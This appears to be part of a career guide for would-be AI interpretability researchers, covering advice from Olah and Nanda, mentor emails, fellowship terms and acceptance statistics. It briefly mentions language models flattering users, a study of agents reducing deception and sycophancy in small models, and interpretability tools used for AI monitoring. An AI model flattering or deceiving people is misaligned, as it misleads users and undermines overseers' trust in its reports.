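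Nanda calls public research the best credential for a career in the field. A finished project with an honest account of its limits is good evidence whether the author is a doctoral student or someone working alone. A blog post is enough to start, and he thinks people overestimate the standard for posting a paper online or submitting one to a workshop. He respects a careful negative result more than an overstated positive one. Recruiters at Anthropic, Olah's company, seem to agree, since *Shape how AI meets the world* advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

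Nanda's plan doesn't teach enough engineering. Staff at industry labs work in a large codebase shared with hundreds of colleagues, and weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. Small experiments at home barely teach this skill. Ruth, the invented student, would learn it in a programming job, which is another point in favour of the internship.

### Combining skills

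Olah's more general advice on choosing skills uses the idea of a Pareto frontier, the set of people whom nobody beats at everything at once. You can reach it by being the best at one thing, but universities train many people to try. It is often easier to be fairly good at two things that few people combine, as Olah was with machine learning and drawing. He told 80,000 Hours that the possible combinations are nearly endless and that a combination also has to be useful, so you need some judgement to choose among them.

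Olah's own pair of skills is probably less of an advantage today, since AI tools can help almost anyone make a decent diagram. Statistics and interpretability might be a better choice, because a field with many exciting results needs people who can tell which of them are real. Security is another possibility, as Anthropic has had successful research fellows from cybersecurity, as well as from physics and mathematics, and some of its fellows' projects deal with AI-assisted hacking.

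### Practising research taste

Research taste is the ability to pick good problems and good ways to attack them. It develops slowly because you may need months of work to discover that a problem was a bad choice. Olah's favourite exercise gets you feedback sooner. You write a list of problems you think might be important, and a mentor rates each from one to ten. If you disagree with a rating, you ask about it or run the experiment to find out who was right.

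Nanda adds that you should write down your own ratings before you see the mentor's. You can do something similar without a mentor by reading a paper's introduction and predicting the methods and main results before you read on.

The exercise teaches you your mentor's taste, including its mistakes, and Nanda says many mentors don't have good taste. Olah himself tries to work on problems he thinks other researchers undervalue, which he compares to beating the stock market. Few others shared his bet that people could understand neural networks, and a typical machine-learning researcher in 2014 might well have rated it low. So a low rating is a reason to ask your mentor why, and you may still decide to pursue the idea.

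Asking a chatbot for the ratings is currently a poor substitute. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and humans an estimated 77%. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

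Olah distinguishes taste from technique, which covers everything from training a model to using a code editor quickly. He recommends learning technique through pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, because experts do many useful things they would never think to explain.

### Writing to a possible mentor

Besides giving ratings, a good mentor suggests problems, finds flaws you are too close to the work to see, and pushes you to abandon a project that isn't working. Later, the mentor can vouch for you to employers. Nanda was surprised by how much a weekly meeting helped the people he supervised.

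Many people look for a mentor by emailing strangers, and Olah says 99% of the cold emails he gets are terrible. Some senders want him to do their homework. Others politely say they would like to get into machine learning and ask for a half-hour call, but they are unlikely to get a reply either. With so little competition, he says, it isn't hard to write the best email a researcher receives that week. He suggests choosing someone you would be excited to work with, preferably somebody a little less famous, reading their work properly, and asking questions that only a careful reader could ask.

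Olah spent about a week on his email to Yoshua Bengio, much of it reading papers, and the email was a few paragraphs long. Bengio was famous, but he had put out a call for PhD students and was expecting to hear from people like Olah. Someone who writes to an equally famous researcher without such an invitation should expect worse odds.

Nanda also receives requests for mentorship, and he automatically answers them by telling people to apply to his training programme. He suggests writing to the first author of a paper, who is usually more junior than the last author and has more time. The email should be short and easy to skim, with the most impressive facts about you in the first sentence or two. The request should be small, such as a chat about the paper or comments on a project idea, and may lead to mentoring if it goes well.

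Olah and Nanda both want a short email with a lot of work behind it, but they differ on what to put first. Olah stresses the other person's research, while Nanda wants to know quickly who is writing. Nanda's advice is harder to follow without a degree or a well-known employer, but a project can take the place of either. Ruth could open by saying that 40 strangers use her tool, then explain that she ran the author's method on her own network and got an odd result, and ask one question about it.

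The odd result is the most valuable part of that email. Since Olah gave his advice in 2021, language models have made it easy to write an intelligent-sounding paragraph about anyone's paper, so such a paragraph is now weaker evidence of interest. Nanda thinks a link to research that builds on the recipient's work still counts, because the research takes effort.

Collaborators are much easier to find than mentors. Nanda suggests looking in online interpretability groups, local AI safety groups, and universities, where a PhD student may be interested even if no professor is. One advantage of a degree over a year at home is that an enrolled undergraduate can approach that student in person.

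### Fellowship programmes

Olah's essay lists residencies and grants, but it dates from May 2020 and such programmes often open, close and change their terms, so the list is best treated as names to look up. In 2025, Nanda suggested Open Philanthropy's early-career funding for people retraining in AI safety. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

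For safety research, the obvious places to apply are now fellowship programmes, which pay people to do research under a mentor for some months. Two of the best known are the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a nonprofit whose fellows work with researchers from many organisations. These are their recent terms:

| | Anthropic Fellows, cohorts starting May and July 2026 | MATS, winter 2027 |
|---|---|---|
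| Length | Four months | 12 weeks |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | $1,600 a week, plus housing, travel and weekday meals |
| Computing budget | About $15,000 a month | Up to $16,000 a month for technical projects |
| Visas | No sponsorship; fellows need the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | J-1 support for the US, none for London |
| Entry | Fluent Python and a strong technical background | Aged 18 or over by the start; all backgrounds welcome |

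When Anthropic advertised these 2026 places, it reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time job offers. In its announcement for the following January's cohort, which had an October deadline, the company counted more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It said that over 65% had published work and over 35% of those from past cohorts had joined Anthropic. The lower percentages may reflect different measures rather than worse results, since some people turn down job offers and papers can take months to be published.

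Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and that it cares much more about whether they can do research than about credentials. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook. Neither programme requires a first degree.

MATS is the better prospect for a foreigner who wants to work in the United States, but it doesn't say in its *Frequently asked questions* whether its J-1 visa suits somebody with no degree, so an applicant without one would need to check with MATS before relying on it. MATS also warns there that applicants may be disqualified for using a language model to write any part of the application, except where a form allows it. Applications for the summer 2027 programme, which runs from 1 June to 20 August, open on 17 December.

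Competition for these places is fierce. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022. In winter 2023–24 it accepted 15% of 429 applicants, with rates for individual mentors ranging from 2.6% to 33% (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*). The overall acceptance rate was 4.3% in summer 2025. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and about 120 got offers, according to an unsigned analysis (MATS, 2026) that seems to come from inside the organisation.

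In the same analysis, a publication record was the most consistent good sign across cohorts. References from people at AI safety organisations also seemed to help applicants get in. Repeat applicants did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards.

Almost nothing on the application predicted the mentors' ratings well. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, education, coding scores and, for the later cohorts, reviewers' marks together accounted for 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. The analysis included fewer than 70 fellows per cohort. All of them had already passed a tough selection, so education may matter more among the people MATS rejected. Still, rejection by such a noisy process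 is weak evidence that you can't do research.

### Jobs, and the missing odds

Olah entered Google through an internship. Anthropic doesn't offer internships, and its fellowship is the nearest equivalent. Applicants can also apply directly for a permanent job. Anthropic encourages people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, since its engineers do a lot of research and are authors on all its papers.

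Anthropic says that about half its technical staff have PhDs, but that "plenty of brilliant colleagues never went to college". Its early 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, asked for at least a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". It also asked for a strong record of scientific research in any field and some work on interpretability. For most school-leavers, the research record is the harder condition to meet. Visa law also applies regardless of what an employer counts as equivalent experience.

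An applicant without a degree can't work out their chance of success from any of this. "Plenty" is vague, and it leaves out everyone who applied and failed. The 40% of Anthropic fellows who got job offers had already been admitted to the fellowship. If Anthropic admitted 5% of applicants, roughly the recent rate at MATS, 100 applications would lead to about two job offers, and we don't know how many of those would go to people without degrees.

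MATS comes closest to publishing the right figures. In winter 2023–24, 3% of the 63 people it admitted had no college education, which is about two people. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that about 2% of applicants had none in each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. These figures show that people without any college have got in, but not that missing college does no harm. They describe different cohorts, and admitting one fewer person without college would have halved the 3% figure. "No college" also covers both an 18-year-old with a good blog and a programmer with 15 years' experience.

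### How AI changes the route

Beginners can now use a language model as a tutor. Nanda recommends giving it a paper and asking for exercises, or explaining an idea in your own words and asking what you got wrong. Because models tend to flatter users, he suggests pretending that someone else wrote the explanation. In 2025 he said that one group of his MATS fellows had been much better than the group six months earlier, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better AI tools.

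Every other applicant has the same tutor, though, and AI agents have started doing some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

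Each of those problems came with a score to improve. Nanda also starts beginners on well-defined problems because they are the easiest to learn from. Such problems are still good practice, but improving on a known measure is no longer strong evidence of a promising researcher. Finding a question nobody had thought to ask, or showing that an accepted result is wrong, is probably better evidence. The *TASTE* results suggest that models are still poor at judging which research is worth doing.

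The field's aims are also changing. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December 2026, announced that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Nanda had already turned against complete reverse engineering by 2025, calling it "basically doomed". A beginner who learns the field from its famous papers, many of them Olah's, could easily spend a year on a goal that Olah's own company no longer puts first. Beginners would do well to read what the main teams have written in the past few months before starting anything longer than a sprint.

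Lindsey is more hopeful about tools that translate a network's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic already uses them for some of its monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Finding out when such a tool's translations are wrong would be a good project for someone working at home, if the tool runs on an open model.
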